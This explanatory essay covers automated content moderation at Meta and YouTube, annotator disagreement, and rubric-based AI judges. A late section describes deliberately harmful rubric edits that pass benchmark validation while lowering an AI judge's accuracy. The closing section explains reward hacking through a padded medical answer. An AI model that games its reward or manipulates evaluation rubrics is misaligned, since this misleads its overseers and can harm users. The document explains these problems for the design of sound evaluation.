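| Instagram's longer guidelines | No nudity, with exceptions for mastectomy scars and breastfeeding | Probably remove |
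| Facebook's Community Standards, which also cover Instagram | No uncovered female nipples, with an exception for breast cancer awareness | Keep |
| The classifier | Patterns learned from images | Removed |

Facebook asked the Oversight Board to drop the case because the post was back up and nobody disagreed about it anymore. It also wanted the Board to judge only the outcome, regardless of whether a person or a program had removed the post. The Board refused, holding that the user was entitled to a full explanation and that relying on automation without adequate human oversight was part of the problem.

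The most direct fault was in how the policy was applied. The written exception covered the post, but the automated system failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Unlike the fact about the storm, which Ruth's form never received, the decisive fact here was in the post itself.

The mistake lasted so long because no human checked it. A moderator who read Portuguese would probably have restored the post within minutes of seeing the appeal.

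Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab’s comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, blamed the rule itself. They argued that this was not an isolated mistake, because the policy removes nudity by default and makes few exceptions. The Board found the published versions of the rule inconsistent and pointed out that inaccurate enforcement of a rule about female nipples mostly affects women, but it did not ask Facebook to abandon the rule.

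Fixing any one of these three faults could have saved the post. Better text recognition, however, helps only with exceptions the company has already thought of. Allowing all nipples would make this exception unnecessary, but it would be somewhat worse for the people the rule is meant to spare. Human review on appeal can help even with an exception nobody has written down, if the user appeals and the reviewer has the authority to depart from the policy.

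Meta improved its text recognition in July 2021. During 30 days in early 2023, the change sent to human review 2,500 posts that would previously have been removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). The software picked out posts that might qualify for the exception, and people decided whether they did.

### When an exception is worth writing

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards helps explain why a platform writes such detailed exceptions. Let D be the extra cost of settling a question in advance, and s the amount saved each time someone applies the resulting rule instead of working out the answer from a general standard. The rule pays for itself when the number of cases, n, is large enough:

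n > D / s

If it costs $60,000 to draft the breast cancer exception, translate it and teach it to moderators, and the exception saves 50 cents of a moderator's time per post, it would take 120,000 posts to recover the cost. A platform with 30,000 such posts a year, roughly the rate Meta found in early 2023, would get there in four years. A forum with 30 a year would need 4,000 years, so it should rely on its moderators' judgment instead.

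One rule can settle many cases only if they are similar enough. Kaplow points out that even when a type of behaviour is common, its circumstances can vary so much that most of a detailed rule's provisions would never be used. Detailed provisions are more likely to be used on a large platform, where a situation that affects one post in ten million may still come up every day.

AI judges can lower both s and D. If a model can work out an unusual case for one cent more than a routine one, s falls to one cent, and the exception pays for itself only after six million posts. But D also falls, because a model needs no training sessions. If D drops to $1,200, the break-even point returns to 120,000 posts. Cheap AI judgment is therefore not automatically a reason to replace detailed rules with broad standards.

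Another reason to keep detailed rules is Kaplow's argument that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Someone preparing a cancer campaign can look up a published exception beforehand, but not how a model will interpret "be considerate".

Even a well-drafted exception leaves some judgment to whoever applies it. To apply an exception for "breast cancer awareness", a moderator has to recognise the purpose of a post. This is fairly easy when the image has a title explaining it, but much harder when people quote, joke or use a word in a new way.

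### Quoting, joking and reclaiming

People often repeat a hateful statement to condemn it. A rule can allow this in a single line, but the post condemning the statement contains the same offending words as the original, so the reviewer has to work out why the author used them. In its 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board reports that users told it Meta had removed posts that condemned or mocked hate speech. The Board blames automated systems, and sometimes human reviewers, for failing to tell these posts from hate speech.

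Satire raises the same difficulty. In 2021 the Board considered a cartoon meme in which a sweating man, his face covered by a Turkish flag, has to choose between two buttons, one labeled that the Armenian genocide is a lie and the other that the Armenians deserved it. The meme's point was that the two excuses contradict each other, but Facebook removed it. The Board overturned the decision and recommended that Facebook publish its exception for satire, which users could not see, and give moderators enough time and access to local experts to assess satirical posts.

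A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use about themselves, often with pride. In a 2022 case, an Instagram account about queer culture in the Arab world posted a list of derogatory words for effeminate men, with the stated aim of taking away the words' power. Meta's policy allowed such posts throughout, but the company removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another complaint and finally restored it.

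Meta's policies deal with uncertain motives partly by asking authors to make their intent clear. This gives the reviewer something to look for, but it favours people who write with a moderator in mind. Satire often works because the author doesn't announce it, and people talking to their own community may see no need to explain a word everyone there uses.

Users can also supply the missing context after a post is removed. On the Board's recommendation, Meta began letting people who appealed say why they had posted. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and about four in five of the users who appealed chose a reason. Almost a third of those who chose one said the post was a joke, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. Some were presumably lying, so somebody still has to judge the explanations.

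Hateful posts can also look harmless. The Oversight Board describes a Polish post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves and a reference to spring cleaning. The user admitted to transphobia in their profile. Facebook's automated systems missed these clues, although the policy already banned the message. CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, gave the example of an AI-made video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz. Its caption was "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

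A platform can add the juice box emoji to its instructions, but users can then switch to another. This is the fastest kind of *revision*, and a list of banned codes will always be somewhat out of date. Language models may help because they can interpret a new pun before anyone lists it. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports that Meta is already using one to find advertisements that look innocent but direct people to illegal material.

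### YouTube without most of its reviewers

York and McSherry recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. In mid-March 2020, YouTube sent moderators home and let its classifiers remove more videos without human review. The table uses approximate figures from YouTube's transparency reports to show what happened.

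| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

People appealed about 3% of removals in both periods, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second, as one would expect if reviewers had been preventing many of the classifiers' false alarms.

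The share of removals that were mistakes is harder to estimate. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of all removals from April to June, up from 0.7%. This probably understates the error rate, because many people don't bother to appeal. Half of the appeals succeeded, but the error rate for all removals is probably lower than that, since people are more likely to appeal if they have a good case. The true rate could be anywhere between 1.4% and 50%.

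The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of automation. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where it considered a missed video worse than a wrongful removal. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from the stricter threshold it chose. It also put more staff on appeals, and the mix of videos may have changed during lockdown.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human moderators because the machines were less precise. People had continued to review appeals, so YouTube could tell that removals had become less accurate. If classifiers had also decided the appeals, many of the reinstated videos might have stayed down, and the removals would have looked more accurate in YouTube's reports.

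### Tests of newer checkers

YouTube's classifiers could not read a written policy, so their mistakes don't show how well an AI judge that can read one would do. Several studies from 2025 tested more recent systems on hard cases. David Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. All five flagged too many reclaimed slurs and posts arguing against hate speech, and missed too much indirect hate. Words for groups, such as "black", often influenced the result. But these services apply their own categories, so the study doesn't test what happens when a platform supplies its exceptions in a prompt.

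Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including general language models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often gave different results for the same sentence. Some flagged slurs even in positive sentences, while others gave more weight to context. A platform that switches models could therefore change how it treats reclaimed slurs without editing its policy.

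The accuracy of automated hate speech detection also varies widely by language. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues had people label a random sample of tweets for hate speech, drawn from those posted in eight languages on one day in September 2022. Publicly available detection models did much worse on these tweets than on the datasets researchers normally use for testing, and did especially badly in non-European languages. One reason was that the models confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones.

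All of these systems are old, and current models are much better at following long instructions and reading other languages. The studies are more useful as a guide to designing tests, which should include real posts, many languages, and pairs of posts that use the same words for opposite purposes.

### Meta's change in 2026

In January 2025 Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that using automated systems to look for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company scaled back automatic scanning for less serious violations. Fourteen months later, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside moderation firms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of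 AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models.

In early tests, Meta's new systems caught twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta reports that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang, emoji and niche subcultures. Meta promised to deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still decide the riskiest cases, including appeals by users whose accounts Meta had disabled.

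The change was soon under way. In June the *Financial Times* reported that AI already handled about half of the review work, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, recounts. By the end of the year, Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of it for certain formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). (Hutchinson applies the 90% to all review.)

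In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the result was "a mess" (summarised in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the AI systems often misread nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. They added that some of the remaining teams have half their former staff, and that users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected, even if they know someone at the company.

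Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true. The employees see the cases that go wrong, and some may fear for their jobs, while Meta reports an average from tests it designed.

### What an average hides

An invented example shows how a system can be better on average but worse for many users. Suppose people and an AI system each remove 10,000 posts, of which 9,000 are in major languages and 1,000 in smaller ones. People are wrong 10% of the time in every language, so they make 1,000 mistakes. The AI system is wrong 8% of the time in the major languages and 15% in the smaller ones:

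0.08 × 9,000 + 0.15 × 1,000 = 720 + 150 = 870

In this example, total mistakes fall by 13%, but mistakes affecting users of the smaller languages rise by 50%. Meta's announcements don't give error rates by language, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening. The Oversight Board warned in 2024 against judging models by English tests, or by combined tests in which English is over-represented.

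Errors in rare cases are even harder to see in an average. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Even if a system wrongly removed all of the roughly 2,500 breast cancer posts a month that Meta's text recognition now keeps from being removed, the overall error rate would hardly change.

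An average also counts every mistake equally, even though wrongly removing a post about cancer symptoms could delay someone's diagnosis, while removing a holiday photograph is only a nuisance. Missed violations vary just as much in severity. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that weak moderation in the Global South can become a matter of public safety, because online abuse there has sometimes turned into persecution offline. A company could give more weight to serious mistakes, but someone would have to decide how much worse each kind is.

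The number of mistakes can also fall because a company removes less. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But Social Media Today pointed out that fewer removals will naturally produce fewer wrongful ones, and that Meta's proactive action against bullying had dropped by 20%.

### What counts as a mistake

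Meta publishes a measure of wrongful removals called precision, the share of removed posts that did violate its policies. To calculate it, people review a sample of removed posts and label each one according to the written policy (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026, with language models doing more of the work, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). This is modest evidence that moderation has not become worse overall, though it can't show what happened in particular languages or to posts that should have been removed.

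A precision score also treats the policy as correct. If the policy had no exception for breast cancer awareness, removing the Brazilian post would have counted as a success. Facebook's removals of breastfeeding photographs before it changed its policy would also count as correct. A reviewer who thinks a rule gives an absurd result can say so, but the score counts any departure from the rule as an error. It therefore measures only how well a checker follows the text, which is just part of what a good moderator does.

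Labels can change even when the policy doesn't. Meta retrained its reviewers in 2025, which changed how they labelled samples and raised its estimate of how much nudity people saw. In early 2026 it began using AI for these estimates as well, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By its next report, the estimated share of Facebook views that contained nudity had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, which may be right, but it had apparently changed how it measured nudity at about the same time. If similar models both enforce a policy and check the results, they may misapply it in the same way, and the figures won't show the errors.

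Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes testing the new systems against a different benchmark, the decisions of the company's most experienced reviewers. Those decisions could reflect some of the reviewers' unwritten standards as well as the policy. But the test will show what the systems have missed only if it includes the right cases and the reviewers have time to consider them.

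In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's approach, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of moderators to horrific material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language and may not keep up with fast-moving crises. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

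In October the Oversight Board began a study of language models in moderation, and Meta has given it confidential access to the new system for this work. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public how companies should audit such systems and when they should pass a case to a person. An audit will need correct labels to compare the verdicts with. At Meta, two people may label the same post, and if they disagree, a third breaks the tie. The published precision score doesn't show how often they disagree.

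## Annotation studies: whether standards exist before reviewers see the cases

Reviewers may form part of their standard while looking at the cases, and careful reviewers may form different standards. Most attempts to turn review into automated checks assume that reviewers already have a standard, which somebody can write down or infer from their verdicts for the checker to apply. Bringing in a third labeller to break a tie similarly assumes that the item has a correct label, which one of the first two missed. Studies of annotators, who label data or grade AI outputs, can test whether standards form during review and whether they differ between reviewers, because it is easy to show fifty people the same item or to show one person an item twice.

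### Forming criteria while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. GPT-4 then writes candidate checks for each criterion, as short programs or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those marks. In a trial on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen chose checks using grades for 16 of them. The chosen checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones.

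The researchers then watched nine practitioners who had built products with language models use the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The participants had to build checks for the answers GPT-3.5 gave when it extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Most started with EvalGen's suggested criteria, but two graded some outputs first.

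The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. One of them, P8, at first marked an output as bad if any extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, P8 wanted only most of the entities to be proper nouns. P8 also twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A checker fitted to those grades would have learned a standard that P8 no longer held.

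Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people can't completely determine the criteria before judging some outputs. Not all of their examples support such a strong claim. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but P5 meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while P9 only wanted the # sign removed. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the # sign and so matched P9's grades but not P5's. Someone could have settled this in advance by asking them what they meant. P8's change is better evidence, because the original rule was clear and P8 still abandoned it. Even so, P8 may have relaxed the rule only because so many outputs failed it.

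The participants might also have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced, but a 40-minute session is too short to test this.

### Later studies of drift

*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among six software engineers and doctoral students, who wrote criteria for a hospital intake chatbot while reading 50 of its exchanges. They started from their own experience and revised the criteria as they read. They could easily pick out bad answers but struggled to say what was wrong with them. They also disagreed about what they wanted. One participant told the chatbot to skip the sympathetic small talk that two others counted as a strength.

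In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, teaching experts made a chatbot's grading criteria more descriptive during a review that included real outputs. This is weaker evidence that seeing outputs changes standards, since a more descriptive criterion may express the same standard. Tool builders have already begun deriving scoring criteria from outputs, as in the system presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026). But neither the EvalGen study nor the MetricMate one had a comparison group that wrote criteria without seeing any outputs, so it's hard to say how much the outputs changed people's minds.

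A larger study suggests that some apparent drift is noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically 23 days apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a 10-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice, and a person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points to show clearly that their opinion had changed.

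The researchers did not detectably change how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility. They seem to have had a fairly settled standard and applied it inconsistently, much as Goldberg's psychologists did. This differs from P8's case, but the researchers were rating a familiar type of work on eight dimensions somebody else had chosen.

The study also used the first round of ratings to tune the system that selected AI ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the rise in the repeated idea's rating. That correction is uncertain, because the rise may have been chance. Still, a developer who tunes a checker to one round of ratings can't tell how much of the improvement would hold up in another.

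### How kappa measures agreement

Two reviewers can agree often just because most of the work is acceptable. Annotation researchers therefore report statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, p(o), with the agreement expected by chance, p(e):

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Suppose Ruth and a colleague independently decide the same 100 claims. Both approve 85, both refuse 5, and they split on the other 10, with each approving five that the other refuses. They agree on 90% of the claims. But each approves 90 claims, and if they had approved claims at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

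Now suppose half the claims are bad, so that both reviewers approve 45, both refuse 45 and they again split on 10. Chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80, although they disagree as often as before. Kappa can therefore be low because bad cases are rare or because reviewers are unreliable. It also can't show whether Ruth and her colleague were careless on those ten claims or have different views of what is reasonable.

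### Disagreement that persists

To separate these two explanations, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected far more labels per item than usual. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider from definitely false to definitely true to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After they removed unreliable workers and unusable items, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

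If people were making random errors around one true answer, their ratings should form a single hump. The researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then tested which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second hump with more than a fifth of the total weight, and the extra humps generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting has to be forceful, and whether something is true because a person confessed it.

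A single peak was enough to describe the judgments for most pairs, so the results don't show that every label is a matter of opinion. The researchers found that a second reading recurs across people, but they didn't ask the same people twice, so they couldn't tell whether each person would stick to their reading. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper, treats such variation as an inherent feature of understanding language.

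A majority vote can hide a minority reading almost completely. Suppose 60% of careful annotators would call a certain type of joke acceptable, 40% would call it abusive, and none would change their minds. A platform has 1,000 such jokes to label. The table shows how the labels depend on the number of randomly chosen annotators who vote on each joke.

| Annotators per joke | Labelled acceptable | Labelled abusive |
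|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 648 | 352 |
| 101 | about 980 | about 20 |

(With three annotators, the majority reading wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.)

More votes would bring the labels closer to the truth if the 40% were making mistakes, but if they have a different, reasonable standard, more votes only make the disagreement harder to see. A checker that approved all the jokes would match about 98% of the labels in the last row, yet four in ten annotators would object to every approval. The platform may still need a single rule, but it should choose that rule knowing about the disagreement. Keeping the individual votes would make this possible.

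### Carelessness and missing information

Some researchers think that much disagreement is just error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "She started the book," which suggests that she was reading it but could mean that she was writing it. Annotators disagreed about what followed from such sentences, although usually only one label was correct. The paper attributes this to people having trouble imagining a different scenario, in which case keeping both answers would mean keeping a mistaken one.

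Carelessness also contributes to disagreement. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data, 14 of the 509 workers accounted for every case in which two people's ratings were abnormally far out of line. A project that collects only three labels per item may not be able to identify such workers.

Missing facts are another possible cause of disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by showing people a pair of words, then the sentences containing them, then a whole paragraph. Disagreement, measured by the variance of the ratings, rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The longer texts may have tired people, but they also gave them more to interpret.

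Better evidence that missing facts cause disagreement comes from doctors grading AI answers.

### How doctors wrote and applied HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades language models' answers to health questions against criteria that doctors wrote separately for each conversation. 262 doctors took part. Each criterion describes something the answer should contain or avoid and is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews on questions with a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

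HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that several doctors validated and that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 doctors' judgments of whether an answer met one of these criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. Since doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is a little under 0.4, which is modest for criteria that experts had already written and validated.

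The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so lenient or harsh doctors were not the main problem. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the rest mostly to noise that depends on the particular case, but it must also include real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't.

Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary context. They disagreed in 13.4% when the facts were clear but medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. This supports the view that better-prepared cases would reduce disagreement. However, the effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison is between different questions. Nobody tested whether adding the missing facts to a question would reduce disagreement.

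No doctor graded the same case twice, so the data also can't separate lasting differences of opinion from day-to-day inconsistency. Inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement. In a breast biopsy study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined a sample they had diagnosed as atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

In two medical benchmarks, AI judges agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. In one, on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, pairs of doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 overall. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that in the other, MedHELM, a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians did with each other, at 0.47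 against 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas think this is because the AI judges are more consistent, not because they have better judgment.

### From separate criteria to an overall judgment

The doctors in this analysis judged one criterion at a time, so their judgments can't show whether the sum of HealthBench's points matches what a doctor would think of the whole answer. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, partly drops this assumption by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten.

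Studies that compare rubrics with overall judgments have mixed results. *ResearchQA* (2025) found that rubrics helped AI judges predict which of two scholarly answers experts would prefer, but in JudgmentBench, scoring with a rubric worked less well than comparing whole outputs. The type of criterion may matter. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports that instructors and an AI grader agreed well on physics skills with explicit evidence, such as converting a vector from one form to another, but less well when they had to judge several steps of reasoning together. Human graders had the same difficulty.

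School examiners have long dealt with this by combining descriptions with examples. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces a guide for scoring essays by overall impression. According to the guide, its list of features "cannot perfectly describe every response", so a committee of expert readers also chooses sample essays for each score. An AI judge could use such samples too, if its builder included them in the prompt.

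Recent expert rubrics are larger. Chen and colleagues list a financial benchmark with 15,656 criteria for 928 tasks and a Chinese legal benchmark with 12,337 criteria. But more criteria don't guarantee a better standard. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found confirmed errors in expert-written financial rubrics. In a blind comparison on 45 queries, three experienced analysts each preferred automatically generated rubrics to those written by experts, although the analysts worked for the organisation that built the generator.

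### Rubric edits that pass validation

People keep editing a rubric for clarity once it is in use. They usually test each new version on a benchmark of answers that people have already compared, and accept it if the judge agrees with those people as often as before. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports that edits can pass this test and still reduce a judge's accuracy on other cases by up to 27.9 percentage points.

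*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments more fully. An AI judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with people's on a benchmark and on a separate set of target cases. The table shows the judge's accuracy on the target cases with three rubrics: the original, one tuned only to the benchmark, and one produced by deliberately searching for edits that would do harm without lowering the benchmark score.

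| Benchmark and target cases | Original rubric | Tuned to the benchmark | Deliberately harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness; real-world questions | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| General helpfulness; creative writing | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF; RMB (both on harmlessness) | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Anthropic's data; PKU-SafeRLHF (both on harmlessness) | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

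The 27.9-point drop is in the third row, where the judge's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. A malicious editor could cause a drop that large, and a very unlucky one might. Ordinary tuning is a better guide to accidental damage, and it changed accuracy on the target cases by between −4.7 and +2.4 points.

In blind comparisons, both AI evaluators and people tended to prefer the harmful rubrics to the originals. The harmful rubrics kept sensible criteria but changed which ones counted most. For example, one pair of answers responded to the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" The original rubric favoured a reply that said no and explained why cheating is unfair. The edited rubric required the judge to consider the concrete risk of misuse and not to reward ethical warnings, so the judge preferred a bare "No, I do not cheat when playing games." Both rubrics are about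 avoiding harm, and a person reading the edited one might well consider it an improvement.

The benchmark can miss such a change. Suppose a judge scores each answer out of 10 for explanation and brevity, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and an edit swaps the weights. In the benchmark, the better-explained answer is also the shorter one. It scores 8 for explanation and 6 for brevity, against 5 and 4 for the other answer, so it wins 7.4 to 4.7 before the edit and 6.6 to 4.3 after it. In the target cases, good explanations take more space, and the better-explained answer scores 8 and 3 against 5 and 9. It wins 6.5 to 6.2 before the edit but loses 4.5 to 7.8 after it.

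Dawes's finding that the exact weights hardly matter therefore applies least when improving one quality means sacrificing another. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y do not correlate at all when X and Y themselves correlate at −0.8. A benchmark with few such conflicts between qualities can't be used to test whether the weights are right.

The usual safeguards gave limited protection. A majority vote of three different AI judges recovered at most 3.7 points, because all three followed the same rubric. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark helped in some settings but did not reduce the 27.9-point drop. Developers also use such judges to label training data, so the damage can spread to the models they train.

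Checking a rubric's wording is not enough either, because a judge may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. But only 16.8% of verdicts changed for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

### When to reopen the criteria

A fixed checker applies the criteria that people had formed by the time they stopped looking at cases. If P8 had built one after the first few outputs, it would have kept rejecting answers that P8 later found acceptable, without showing that anyone might want to reconsider. When two reviewers disagree about a claim, they may discover that nobody has decided what the policy should mean. A checker returns a verdict whether or not that has been decided. Some of the shared understanding that reviewers build in such discussions is what Collins calls collective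 tacit knowledge, and it keeps changing after the checker is fixed.

None of these studies measured how often criteria need reopening. The Duke researchers' weights stayed stable for about three weeks, so people who keep seeing the same kind of work probably don't need to revise their criteria every month. EvalGen's users, who were looking at unfamiliar outputs, wanted changes within 40 minutes. These results suggest reopening the criteria when the work changes, for example when a new model starts producing it or people adapt to the checker.

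A change in the judge model is another reason to repeat validation, even if the criteria have not changed. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends repeating validation regularly because providers can update or retire a model without notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the effect of changing the judge differed in size and direction between written proposals and code reviews, so a test on one type of work may not be valid for another.

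The sample also has to be large enough to include unfamiliar cases. If a new type of claim makes up 1% of Ruth's work, she would need to read 299 randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If she read 16, the number of grades used in EvalGen's trial, her chance would be 15%.

She should also decide some old claims again without looking at her earlier verdicts. If she reverses herself about equally often in each direction, she is probably inconsistent, and rewriting the criteria to match her latest verdicts would add noise to the checker. If she now approves many claims she once refused but rarely refuses ones she once approved, her standard has probably changed, and the firm should ask her why before it edits the form.

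## Training against a checker: what happens to the qualities it leaves out

A gap in a checker's criteria does limited harm while the checker only measures finished work. Ruth's form has no check for a run of dinners just under the cap, so it approves the few that happen to come in. It would approve many more if claimants learned what it doesn't check, though most will never study it that closely. But training a language model against a checker is like letting someone file thousands of claims and repeat whatever gets paid.

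### From a score to a habit

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen, and a checker scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest.

For a maths problem, the checker can compare the result with the known answer, and for code it can run tests. Medical advice has no such simple check, so developers often use a rubric. The reward is the share of the total weight carried by the criteria that an AI judge marks as met:

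R = Σ wₖhₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and hₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old's fever. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention, so the rubric's author gives the most weight to telling the parent to seek it.

| Criterion | Weight | Padded answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
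| Says to get urgent medical care | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says what temperature counts as a fever | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends regular feeds | 1 | Yes | No |
| Recommends light clothing | 1 | Yes | No |
| Suggests keeping a record of temperatures | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

A checker used only to score these answers would rank them in the wrong order. Using it in training would also make the model less likely to send the parent to a doctor. The size of the padded answer's lead hardly matters, because the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, divides the distance between each answer's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If these were the only two answers in the group, a lead of 0.02 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.2.

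Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score but the quality the score was meant to measure stays flat or falls. A model can do this without intending to cheat. If it happens to write a padded answer that scores well, training reinforces the padding.

### Why developers use rubrics anyway

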